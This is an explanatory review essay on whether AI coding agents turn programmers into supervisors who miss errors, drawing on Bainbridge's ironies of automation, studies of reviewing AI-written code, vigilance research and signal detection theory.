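# From Writing Code to Monitoring It: The Argument That Automation Makes Programmers Passive Supervisors Who Miss Errors

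## The argument and the terms it uses

Programmers who work with AI systems have to check code they did not write. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have argued since at least the early 1980s that people who supervise automation lose practice, stop looking closely, and overlook the machine's errors. Several researchers have since applied this argument to programming. If it holds there, programmers will miss more errors as AI writes more code.

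*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a mistake from a laboratory task. The researchers asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to build short functions with a coding agent, an AI system that plans a change, edits files, runs code and returns finished work. One function had to merge class times that overlap in the same room. The researchers controlled what the agent wrote, and in one version it used "less than or equal to" where the task called for "less than". A class that ends at ten and another that starts at ten do not overlap, but the faulty function joins them into one long booking. The automatic checks that came with the task did not cover that case, so the faulty code passed. Of the twelve participants who received this version, one caught the fault. On average, the twelve rated their confidence that the solution met every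 requirement at about 4 out of 5.

The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality. One participant still said afterwards that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", referring to the test cases and the checks. This task was the hardest of six, and its detection rate of one in twelve was far from typical. Nine of 12 people caught the fault in another task, a billing function that ignored refunds. Dissanayake and colleagues use the term "silent defects" for faults that pass the visible checks and can be found only through inspection, reasoning or further tests.

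In a software team, a second person usually reads the change as well. A programmer who wants to alter the team's shared codebase opens a pull request, a proposed change that other programmers read and then approve, comment on or send back. This reading is called code review. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), an interview study with five practitioners, places code review among several standing safeguards, alongside testing, linting (programs that scan code for suspicious patterns) and the automated pipelines that build and release software. When a coding agent writes the change, the person who asked for it becomes its first reviewer. A colleague who reviews the pull request later may be reading code that nobody has fully understood.

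Human-factors researchers use the term "supervisory control" for instructing an automated system, watching it work and stepping in when it fails. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for the programmer's version, which covers directing the AI tools, evaluating their output and correcting it.

### The chain of premises

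Put as a chain, the argument goes:

1. AI moves programmers' effort from writing code to checking it.
2. People check badly, and there are four reasons for this.
   - Attention fades when someone watches for a long time for a thing that seldom happens.
   - Trust grows with every success, so people end up checking less than the machine's real failure rate warrants.
   - People understand less of what they did not make, which leaves them less to judge it by.
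   - Careful checking costs time and usually turns up nothing, so it rarely pays the person who does it.
3. So more faults get through.

Someone could accept that programmers now check more than they write and still deny that they check badly. The four reasons are also independent. A reviewer can be alert and suspicious, and have plenty of time, but still not know enough about a payment system to see that the code mishandles refunds.

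Evidence that people check badly isn't enough to show that more faults get through. That number depends on how many changes a team makes, how many of those contain a fault, and what share of the faults reviewers miss, and the evidence bears only on the last of these. As an invented example, suppose programmers write 100 changes by hand, 20 of them faulty, and reviewers miss half of the faults, so ten get through. If an agent writes the 100 changes instead, with 12 faulty, and reviewers miss three quarters, nine get through, and the software is slightly better even though the checking is worse. If the agent also lets the team make 200 changes in the same time, at the same fault rate, 18 get through and the software is worse.

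### Where the argument comes from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the argument. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London, wrote the five-page paper about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In her account, the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus two duties that the automation creates: monitoring the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

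Taking over requires practice, which the automation has removed. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a veteran who has only been monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant also becomes harder to recall, since people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn how the process was behaving, whereas an operator responding to an alarm in an automated plant has to act on very little information. Because the plant is already malfunctioning by then, the job requires more skill than usual, even though the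 operator's skills have declined.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was in some ways worse, though it looks easier. She cited research on the limits of sustained attention, and added that operators will not watch a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Her deeper objection would apply even to an operator with perfect concentration. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, yet they ask a person to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task", because the computer works faster and takes more factors into account than the operator can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the results seem "acceptable".

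The monitoring cannot be left to someone with little training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2025), restating Bainbridge in *The ironies of human factors*, write that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at or for. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need manual intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training.

Programmers mostly don't face the time pressure of a plant operator in an emergency, because they can stop, go back and run a finished change again. They can still make the mistake of judging a result by whether it seems acceptable, since plausible code and passing checks make it seem so. Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but she also asked who would notice when the alarm system itself was not working. In the timetable task, the checks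 served as the alarm but did not flag the fault, and eleven people out of twelve handed over the faulty code.

Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, brought the argument to systems that generate text and code. They named the production-to-evaluation shift, in which a worker's effort moves from making an output to judging an output that a machine made, and they grounded it in older studies of three occupations:

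- Pilots whose aircraft gained automation, for instance to detect nearby traffic, did not have less to do. They reported spending more time working with the automation and trying to understand it, at the expense of flying.
- Air traffic controllers who used an unreliable aid for spotting conflicts between aircraft could not monitor it effectively, and detected conflicts better without it.
- Stock traders who went from executing trades to monitoring them could not keep up in real time. They fell back on a coarser view of the market, and missed more trades while they worked through it.

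Extra work, a bad aid and too much volume are rather different problems, and none of them is simply a person's attention wearing out.

For programming, Simkute and colleagues drew mostly on studies of early GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as the programmer typed. Some users compared the work to proofreading. Others said they skimmed the suggestions or scanned them for familiar keywords and structures. In one experiment, people with Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than people with ordinary autocomplete, and those who did finish were no faster. These studies predate the agents that now return whole changes. The paper is also about lost productivity rather than missed errors. A programmer who spends an hour untangling a bad suggestion has lost that time but may well have caught the fault.

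Simkute and colleagues add in a footnote that the shift from production to evaluation is relative, because writing prompts is still a form of production. This qualification matters because programmers who have made the shift will probably not all be equally good at evaluating. A programmer who writes out in detail what a function must do, including what should happen when one class ends as another begins, has already done part of the thinking that a later check requires, unlike someone who types one vague line and waits.

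Others reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkar, 2023) described a move from production to "critical integration", which means deciding where to use AI, how to instruct it, and how to assess its output and fit it into the rest of the work. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) argued that Bainbridge's problems persist with AI and added five new ones, including that people struggle to learn the limits of a system whose workings they cannot see. *Ironies of Programming Automation* (McCabe, Björkman and Engström, 2024) applied Bainbridge's ironies directly to programming with language models.

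### Lapses of attention and other misses

The popular version of the argument is shorter. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* gives the usual picture, in which AI agents do the work and a human operator monitors them and may intervene if something goes wrong. From this picture it is easy to attribute every missed fault to the human getting bored and no longer paying attention, which reduces the four reasons for bad checking to one.

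A vigilance error in the strict sense is narrower than that. It happens when a person watching for a signal misses it because their attention has lapsed, though they would have recognised it at the start of the watch. A rest would have helped that person, but not a reviewer who never opened the file because the last fifty changes were fine, or one who read every line without knowing the rule that the code broke. Endsley also separates these kinds of problem. Her account of why supervisors of automation lose track of what is going on lists problems of vigilance and complacency alongside poor displays and a loss of mental engagement.

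The records that Dissanayake and colleagues kept make it possible to see where people's checking stopped. Participants met a silent defect 71 times with a usable result, and in 43 of those cases the fault was still in the code at the end. The 43 divide as follows:

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
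| Examined a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault and did not manage to repair it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 cases, the participant did more than the study required. The largest group ran checks that could miss the fault, however attentively someone ran them. In the billing task, for example, neither rerunning the supplied example nor running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would expose the fault. The participant had to test a charge and an equal refund for the same member, which should total zero, and thinking of that test depends on understanding the requirements.

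Logs of this kind do not record what participants were thinking. Some of the 23 generic checkers may have been tired, and others may have decided that a laboratory exercise did not deserve more effort. One participant reported putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. The tasks were also short, mostly under ten minutes, so they were poorly suited to detecting attention that fades over long periods of monitoring. The study therefore cannot rule out that vigilance errors are common among people who review code all day, but it does show that people miss many faults even without monitoring for long periods.

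Generative AI adds a way of missing faults that is especially hard to explain as the lapse of a bored supervisor. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) points out that programmers can now evaluate code indirectly, by asking an AI to critique or test it, which saves some of the time and effort of reading. A programmer who does this has decided how to check the code, and the decision may be a good one if the tests are relevant and the programmer knows what they leave out. If it goes wrong, the cause is misplaced trust, too little understanding, or a deadline, and each calls for a different remedy. Shorter review sessions, an obvious thing to try when attention fades, would help with none of these.

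## How far programming has moved from writing code to checking it

The first premise is that programmers write less code and put the effort they save into checking. The evidence for the first part is much better than for the second.

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe put the question to professional software engineers twice, in October 2024 and April 2025. They had 158 eligible respondents the first time and 101 the second, and 95 people took part in both rounds. GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT were the most common tools each time. Participants said whether they felt they spent more or less time on six tasks when using an AI assistant, from 1 (much less) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more). These are the average answers of the 88 people who rated all six tasks both times:

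| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |

In April 2025, 82% of all respondents reported spending less time writing code, and 2% reported spending more. Reviewing was the only task that the full samples rated above the midpoint of 3, and only slightly, at 3.03 and then 3.15, while testing and debugging stayed below it. If most of the effort saved on writing had gone into checking, all three should have been well above 3.

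None of the six ratings changed by a statistically significant amount over the six months. Vella and Blincoe then grouped designing, writing and refactoring as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification, and subtracted the creation average from the verification average. The difference grew significantly, from 0.26 to 0.53, and they take this as evidence of a shift from creation to verification. Creation fell from 2.51 to 2.40, and verification rose from 2.77 to 2.92. Even then, verification was a little under "about the same", so on average people still didn't report checking more than they would without AI.

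The scale also measures only how each task has changed, so it can't show which task takes up more of the week. Suppose a programmer used to write code for 20 hours a week and review it for five, and now writes for 12 and reviews for six. They would report less writing and more reviewing, but still spend twice as long writing as reviewing.

Vella and Blincoe had expected more people to report extra time on reviewing and testing. They explain that programmers don't recognise much of their checking as either. Someone who glances at a suggestion, decides that it won't fit the surrounding code and rejects it has evaluated code, but may think of this as writing. Supervisory engineering work includes such checking. Its evaluating and correcting tasks overlap with what other researchers call review overhead, but directing, which includes writing prompts and supplying context, happens before there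 is any output to review. One participant described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way".

This explanation is plausible, but the questionnaires had no item for supervisory work, so they don't measure how much time it takes. The idea came from participants' written comments, which Vella, a practising software engineer, sorted into themes. Vella and Blincoe offer it as a construct for others to investigate. Part of the missing effort may also be time saved, since 69% of participants reported spending less time on the six tasks overall. That would weaken the first premise but offer little reassurance about errors, because programmers who accept a lot of AI-written code and review no more than before are checking each line less.

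The sample limits what anyone can conclude about programmers in general. The researchers recruited through their professional networks, online communities and nine organisations that agreed to pass on the invitation. New Zealand supplied 41% of the first sample. Everyone in it was using AI assistants at the time, so it excluded people who had tried them and given up. The comparison over time is more reliable because it follows the same individuals, but 82% of them changed their combination of tools between the two rounds, so the effects of growing experience can't be separated from those of better software.

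### Measured time

Recordings of programmers at work suggest that some of the time spent writing code goes to checking it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers work with the August 2022 version of Copilot for up to about 20 minutes. Each programmer then watched a recording of the session and labelled each segment with one of twelve activities. Verifying suggestions took the most time, 22.4% of the session on average, compared with 14.05% for writing new functionality. Dealing with Copilot, which meant prompting it and waiting for, verifying and editing its suggestions, took up 51.5% of the session.

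Programmers often accepted a Copilot suggestion first and read it afterwards, for instance because Copilot was delivering a function one line at a time and the first lines made little sense alone. When Mozannar and colleagues counted the reading done after acceptance, the average time spent verifying such suggestions rose from about 3 seconds to about 15. Programmers who answer a questionnaire about "code review" months later will probably not count this time.

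The 22.4% isn't an estimate for programming in general. Eleven of the 21 participants had never used Copilot, the researchers chose the tasks, and nobody did them without Copilot for comparison. The contrast with writing is also smaller than it looks, because the study labeled thinking about new code and editing one's own code separately from writing.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. When it was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the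 developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

The researchers also labelled what was happening on the developers' screens, in steps of about ten seconds, and analysed 84 hours of recordings. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking for information. Some of that time went to prompting, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and their screens were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. The 9% leaves out some of the checking, because testing and debugging were labelled separately. Even so, checking was far from being these developers' main job.

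The gap between felt and measured speed is also a problem for the questionnaires. Developers in the trial predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, but they misjudged the difference AI made, which is also what Vella and Blincoe asked people to judge. Someone can misjudge their overall speed and still know which activities have shrunk, and the recordings also show that coding takes up less time. The drop for writing code is probably too large to be explained by misjudgement, but misjudgement might explain the 3.15 rating for reviewing.

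METR's later results no longer show a slowdown. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both margins of error include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers avoided working without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason, which probably removed the tasks where AI helped most. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. These results cover total task time, so they don't show whether reviewing AI output still takes about 9% of it.

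People's estimates of how much AI speeds them up have become very large. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. METR doubts that the gains are this large, partly because its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work. It suspects that its staff had in mind the earlier gap between felt and measured speed.

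Counts of AI-written code don't show how far programmers have moved from writing code to checking it either. METR estimates that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produces about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub. That figure covers only one tool and doesn't measure the human effort behind each change. A programmer may have spent an hour specifying and checking a hundred lines, or no time at all. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, makes a related point about an internal Anthropic study in which employees reported a large gain and merged pull requests per engineer rose. Those are the company's own figures, and they measure the volume of output.

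### Checking by colleagues

The extra checking may fall on someone other than the person who uses the AI. Vella and Blincoe cite an analysis by Xu and colleagues of open-source projects before and after they adopted Copilot. Afterwards, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code. The overall gain in productivity came mainly from less experienced developers. The analysis used logged behaviour, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or impressions.

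Commercial data suggest the same. *Vibe Coding* reports that the software-analytics vendor Faros AI had a panel of 22,000 developers by May 2026, and that the time their pull requests spent in review had grown several times faster than individual productivity. This may overstate the effort of reviewing, because a pull request can wait for days before anyone opens it. But if senior programmers do much of the additional reading, a survey asking people how AI has changed their own tasks could easily find only a small average rise in reviewing, even if a few people had much more to review.

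### The objection that supervision is active

The popular version of the argument can also be challenged for calling programmers passive. Vella and Blincoe distinguish supervisory engineering work from the passive monitoring that much automation research blames for people's poor performance. A programmer decides with each prompt what to hand over, and has to judge each result on its own merits because there is no fixed target reading to compare it with, as there would be in an industrial plant.

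Supervisory control has always included more than watching. Thomas Sheridan, one of the researchers who introduced the term, divided it into five stages: planning the work, teaching the machine what to do, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the outcome. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tested how well this scheme fits coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised. The researchers identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing code by hand, and updating "assets", meaning guidance that the developer saves for reuse.

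Only two of the seven stages, monitoring and waiting, resemble the popular picture of the programmer as a passive supervisor. The stages also affect one another, so a vague plan can lead to more correction and review later. When Park and colleagues applied the scheme to Reddit discussions among developers, they found that developers concentrated their effort on planning so that less would go wrong afterwards. The developers also tried to keep the agent to what they had intended, hold it to a higher standard than finishing the task, and keep understanding what it had done.

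For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 professionals, each with at least three years' experience, and surveyed 99 more. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which a person trusts the AI and doesn't review its code carefully. One of the 13 wanted to let a program's users score annotations from 1 to 4 by hovering over them and pressing a key. In his prompt, he described how the feature should behave, where the score should appear and what should happen when the user saved. He then set out three steps, named the parts of the code to change, and told the agent to do only the first.

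Small steps like this were typical. Two participants had plans of 70 steps or more, but never had the agent carry out more than six at once. Nine of the 13 reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working within their own expertise. Participants checked the code by comparing the old and new versions, running tests, stepping through the program with a debugger and trying out the interface by hand. Five tested more systematically with agents than they otherwise would. Survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time. One wrote, "I am always reading the output and steering."

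This is strong evidence against the idea that experienced programmers just sit and watch, but weaker evidence about programmers in general. Huang and colleagues found their survey respondents through GitHub projects related to AI, and 6% of the people they contacted replied. The people they observed were thinking aloud in front of a researcher for 45 minutes, and most people would probably read a change more carefully in that situation than during ordinary work.

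Three of the 13 were exceptions. They were working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent drive the implementation, and did not necessarily read its code. They still supervised it actively, watching its decisions and the program's behaviour. Two refused to let it install additional software packages, and the third used a debugger on code that misbehaved. But this kind of supervision can miss faults that don't show up when the program runs. The timetable function from the laboratory task would have seemed to work until somebody tried two classes that met at ten o'clock. In this small group, the people who knew least about the code also read the least of it.

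### Three kinds of work

Much of the disagreement over "passive" comes from treating different jobs as one. It helps to separate them by what the person does.

Programmers who use code suggestions are still writing code. A suggestion is usually a line or a function, and it appears within code they are already thinking about. The argument about passive supervisors fits this work badly. Participants in the study by Mozannar and colleagues accepted only 34% of the suggestions they saw, so they were hardly watching a reliable system for rare errors. They could still miss an error by accepting a suggestion and never going back to read it.

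Directing one agent means deciding what to build, explaining it, and judging a change that may span several files. Most of the people in the studies by Huang and colleagues and Park and colleagues were doing this. The part of the argument about attention fading during a long watch hardly applies here, because the person keeps having to do things. The parts about trust and understanding apply more readily, because someone can plan a feature carefully, see it work, and stop reading the code that implements it.

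The argument fits best when a programmer approves the work of several agents running at the same time. The programmer attends to something else until finished changes arrive for a decision. Rather like Bainbridge's operator responding to an alarm, the programmer then has little memory of how each change was made, and may be able to judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Even here, the programmer makes a series of separate judgements instead of watching a display for hours, as in the old sense of monitoring, and is passive mainly because they had so little involvement with the code before judging it.

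A programmer can carefully specify and read the work of three agents, or approve everything one agent produces without looking, so the number of agents doesn't by itself make someone a passive supervisor. Some of the developers whose discussions Park and colleagues studied had delegated parts of the supervision to other agents, which takes them further from the code even if only one agent is writing it.

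Working with several agents is common, at least among enthusiasts. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 31 of the 99 respondents mentioned using more than one, and 17 mentioned doing so to run tasks in parallel. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. Neither source shows how often these people approve changes they haven't read, or how much of the day they spend doing it. The work is also hard to time. Some developers in METR's follow-up found it hard to report how long a task had taken because they had worked on something unrelated while the agent finished.

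## Why people miss rare faults when they watch for a long time

Fading attention has the longest experimental record of the four reasons for bad checking, starting with a radar problem in the Second World War. British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter about armoured vehicle crews, recounts that these operators were well trained and clearly motivated, yet missed more blips the longer they had been watching. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he recreated it in a laboratory.

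### Mackworth's clock

Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second. Occasionally it moved two steps at once, and they had to report it. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 double steps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. By either count, at most one step in a hundred was a double step.

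People detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on the effect, plots the results of three early experiments from different laboratories. Participants detected between two-thirds and 85% of the signals at the start, and between about half and three-quarters at the end. In the longest session, which lasted two hours, accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly.

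Mackworth also tried several variations, which Shalev describes:

- Some participants watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and watched again. Their performance recovered completely.
- Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but when a message came after an hour, urging them to try harder, they improved sharply.
- A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. The researchers had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals. It made no difference.

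The telephone result is ambiguous because the message both encouraged people and interrupted them. *The vigilance decrement* treats it as an interruption and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect, which agrees with the danger-zone result. If that is right, telling reviewers to be careful will probably do little for this problem.

Many later experiments found the same decline, usually within the first half-hour. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) combined the results of 37 studies and found that the loss for stationary signals was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, produced bigger losses, which he attributed partly to tired eyes. He also wrote that researchers seldom established how well people could detect a signal before the watch began, and he called the decline "more presumed than established".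 The evidence for a decline is much better now, but the smaller loss for stationary signals still matters when applying Mackworth's result to text on a screen.

### Overload or boredom

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* sorts explanations of the decrement into two main types. On the resource account, watching is demanding and uses up limited mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews defended this view in a 2008 paper, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. The rival account holds that watching is so dull that the mind wanders, so the watcher still has plenty of attention but directs it away from the task.

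People doing vigilance tasks have raised levels of stress hormones, but this is fairly weak evidence that they are more than under-occupied, because sitting still and staring at a pointer for two hours could be stressful simply from boredom. The effect of pace is stronger evidence. Detection is worse, and tends to fall further, when the events to inspect come faster, even when the proportion of signals stays the same. It is also worse when events arrive at irregular intervals, so that the watcher can't rest between them. The resource account predicts both results. It also predicts the result of an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch, while tasks that still took deliberate effort showed the usual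 decline.

The resource account has trouble explaining the effects of complexity. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to monitor, any of which could produce a signal at any time. The decrement was slight or absent over several hours, even though such a task should be exhausting, but participants missed many signals throughout. Warm and his own collaborators later found something similar when they made a task more mentally demanding. Having more to do seems to have relieved boredom. But Jerison found that monitoring three displays at once made the decrement far worse, and Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helps only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returns.

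Short interruptions should help test the resource account, since a supply drained over an hour seems unlikely to refill during a brief telephone message. Jenkins (1958) found that 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. The resource account could still be right if the message made people try harder with what they had left, or if regular pauses kept the supply from running down. McCormack (1958) found that longer interruptions restored people's reaction times more than shorter ones did, as we would expect if a supply were refilling.

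The two accounts are hard to separate, partly because each can explain the other's best results. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that there won't be a single explanation, and that several causes often operate together to different degrees. The two accounts suggest different risks for programmers. If watching drains a mental resource, they would be most likely to miss errors in long stretches of dense, unfamiliar code, whereas if the mind wanders, the risk would be greatest in a run of small changes that all look fine.

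### Seeing worse or objecting less

Both accounts are usually taken to explain why people become worse at noticing signals. But recorded misses can also increase because people become less willing to report what they notice. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities.

Suppose reading a code change leaves a reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty changes seem more suspicious on average than sound ones, but some sound changes seem more suspicious than some faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is how suspicious a change must seem before the reviewer objects. A criterion of 0 is halfway between the averages, and a reviewer with a higher criterion objects only to changes that seem more suspicious.

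If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, two formulas give the results:

hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

A hit is an objection to a faulty change, and a false alarm is an objection to a sound one. Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formulas come from centering the curve for faulty changes at d'/2 and the curve for sound changes at −d'/2, then finding the proportion of each that lies above c.

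As an invented example, take 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty, and a reviewer with a d' of 2. With c at 0, the reviewer catches 84% of the faulty changes and objects to 16% of the sound ones. If c rises to 1, the hit rate drops to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 2%. A third case, in which sensitivity has really fallen, is included for comparison:

| Reviewer | Faulty changes missed (of 50) | Sound changes questioned (of 950) |
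|---|---|---|
| d' = 2, c = 0 | 8 | 151 |
| d' = 2, c = 1 | 25 | 22 |
| d' = 1, c = 0.5 | 25 | 151 |

Moving the criterion from 0 to 1 triples the misses, although the reviewer's sensitivity hasn't changed. Colleagues may even think the reviewer has improved, because more than half of the objections are now justified, up from about one in five. The reviewer whose sensitivity has fallen misses just as many faults but still raises as many false alarms as at the start, so anyone who counts only the misses can't tell the two reviewers apart.

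Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people become less sensitive during a watch or stricter about what they report, and *The vigilance decrement* follows the dispute. Broadbent and Gregory had people look for slightly brighter flashes of light and rate how sure they were each time, and found that sensitivity didn't fall. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a steadily moving clock hand that paused briefly, and found that sensitivity did fall, even in a version of the task where how strict people were couldn't matter. When Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977, he found that people consistently became stricter, and that this often explained the whole decline in detections. Where sensitivity fell by a statistically significant amount, it fell by about 20%. In 1979, Parasuraman found losses of sensitivity only where events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard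 held in memory.

Then the consensus changed. See and colleagues (1995) analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found lower sensitivity at the end of the watch in the great majority of them. Thomson and colleagues (2016) replied that much of this could be an artefact. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but people make hardly any false alarms in an easy task. Since that rate can't go below zero, only the hits fall, and the formulas register a loss of sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make the same criticism of classic vigilance tasks in *Beyond detection rate*.

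To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch for words naming four-legged animals. For one group, they added words for other animals as lures, which people were more likely to report by mistake. The researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures alone and found that people had become stricter over time about what they reported, but no less sensitive to the difference between targets and lures. Fraulini and colleagues objected that Thomson's group had ignored large parts of the literature, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that ruling out any loss of sensitivity goes too far.

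A newer method varies the signal's strength and adds a third possible cause of misses, the lapse, in which a person doesn't respond however obvious the signal is. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found all three changes during a watch: lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. According to Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, later studies with the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses. The stricter criterion is therefore the safest of the three findings, and it least resembles the popular picture of a person who has stopped seeing.

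Craig (1978) suggested that people become stricter because they learn how rare the signals are. They begin by expecting too many signals, so they report too many, then adjust until they make about as many reports as there are signals. His reanalysis of 30 published studies supported this. Teichner had noticed that experimenters usually gave people a short practice with far more signals than the real session would contain, which would create this false expectation. Part of the vigilance decrement may therefore be people correcting an expectation they formed during practice.

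### When faults are rare

If people adjust to how rare a signal is, rarity should cause misses even without a long watch. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger than the others. The proportion of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%. When these rows were more common, people detected a larger share of them and also raised more false alarms.

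In visual search, a person looks through a cluttered picture, such as a simulated X-ray of a bag, and decides whether it contains a target. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed a larger share of the targets when few pictures contained one, mainly because they needed more evidence before they would report a target. Their work made this well known as the low-prevalence effect.

This can be rational. In the example of 1,000 changes, suppose the reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers a missed fault and a false alarm equally bad. The best criterion is then ln((1 − p)/p)/d', where p is the proportion of changes that are faulty. With 5% faulty and a d' of 2, it is about 1.5. The reviewer would miss 34 of the 50 faulty changes and question only six sound ones, for a total of 40 mistakes. A criterion of 0 would lead to 159 mistakes, though only eight of them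 would be missed faults. It would be the best choice only if a missed fault were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true of a payment system, but a reviewer who keeps sending back a colleague's sound code probably doesn't feel that way.

The same rule implies that when a team checks code in several stages, the last reviewer will catch a smaller share of the remaining faults as the earlier stages catch more. Automatic tests and the programmer who directed the agent may remove most of the faults before a colleague reviews the pull request. If 1% of the changes that reach the colleague are faulty, the best criterion for avoiding mistakes rises to 2.3, and the colleague catches only about one fault in ten. Fewer faults reach this reviewer in the first place, and real people won't follow the formula so exactly, but we should still expect the reviewer to catch a smaller share.

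The effect has limits. Fleck and Mitroff found that people rarely missed rare targets if they could take back an answer they had given too quickly, which suggests that some of the misses came from pressing "no" out of habit. Wolfe's group then reported that people still often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves. A code reviewer can usually withdraw an approval before the change goes in, so hasty answers matter less in code review, but a reviewer who believes the change is fine has no reason to withdraw it.

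Faults in AI-written code also may not be rare. Survey respondents in Huang and colleagues' study modified the agent's code about half the time, and someone who does that has little reason to require strong evidence before objecting to it. But many of those modifications probably concern style and design, and the most damaging faults may be much less common. Asking for clearer variable names doesn't necessarily make a reviewer quicker to suspect that the code ignores a refund.

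### Whether code review is a vigilance task

Mackworth's double step was over in a second, but code stays on the screen, and this difference alone may remove much of the problem. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals don't disappear. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals the longer each stays visible, with most of the improvement coming early and none after about four seconds. A reviewer whose mind wanders for ten seconds can look at the same line again if they realise they had stopped reading.

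Reviewers also set their own pace. In Parasuraman's experiments, the fast condition had 30 events a minute and the slow one 15. Nobody evaluates code changes at either rate, and a reviewer can rest without missing anything. The comparison is somewhat inexact, because it isn't clear what should count as an event in code. If each line is an event, a person skimming a long file may well take in 30 a minute, but they still decide when to move to the next one.

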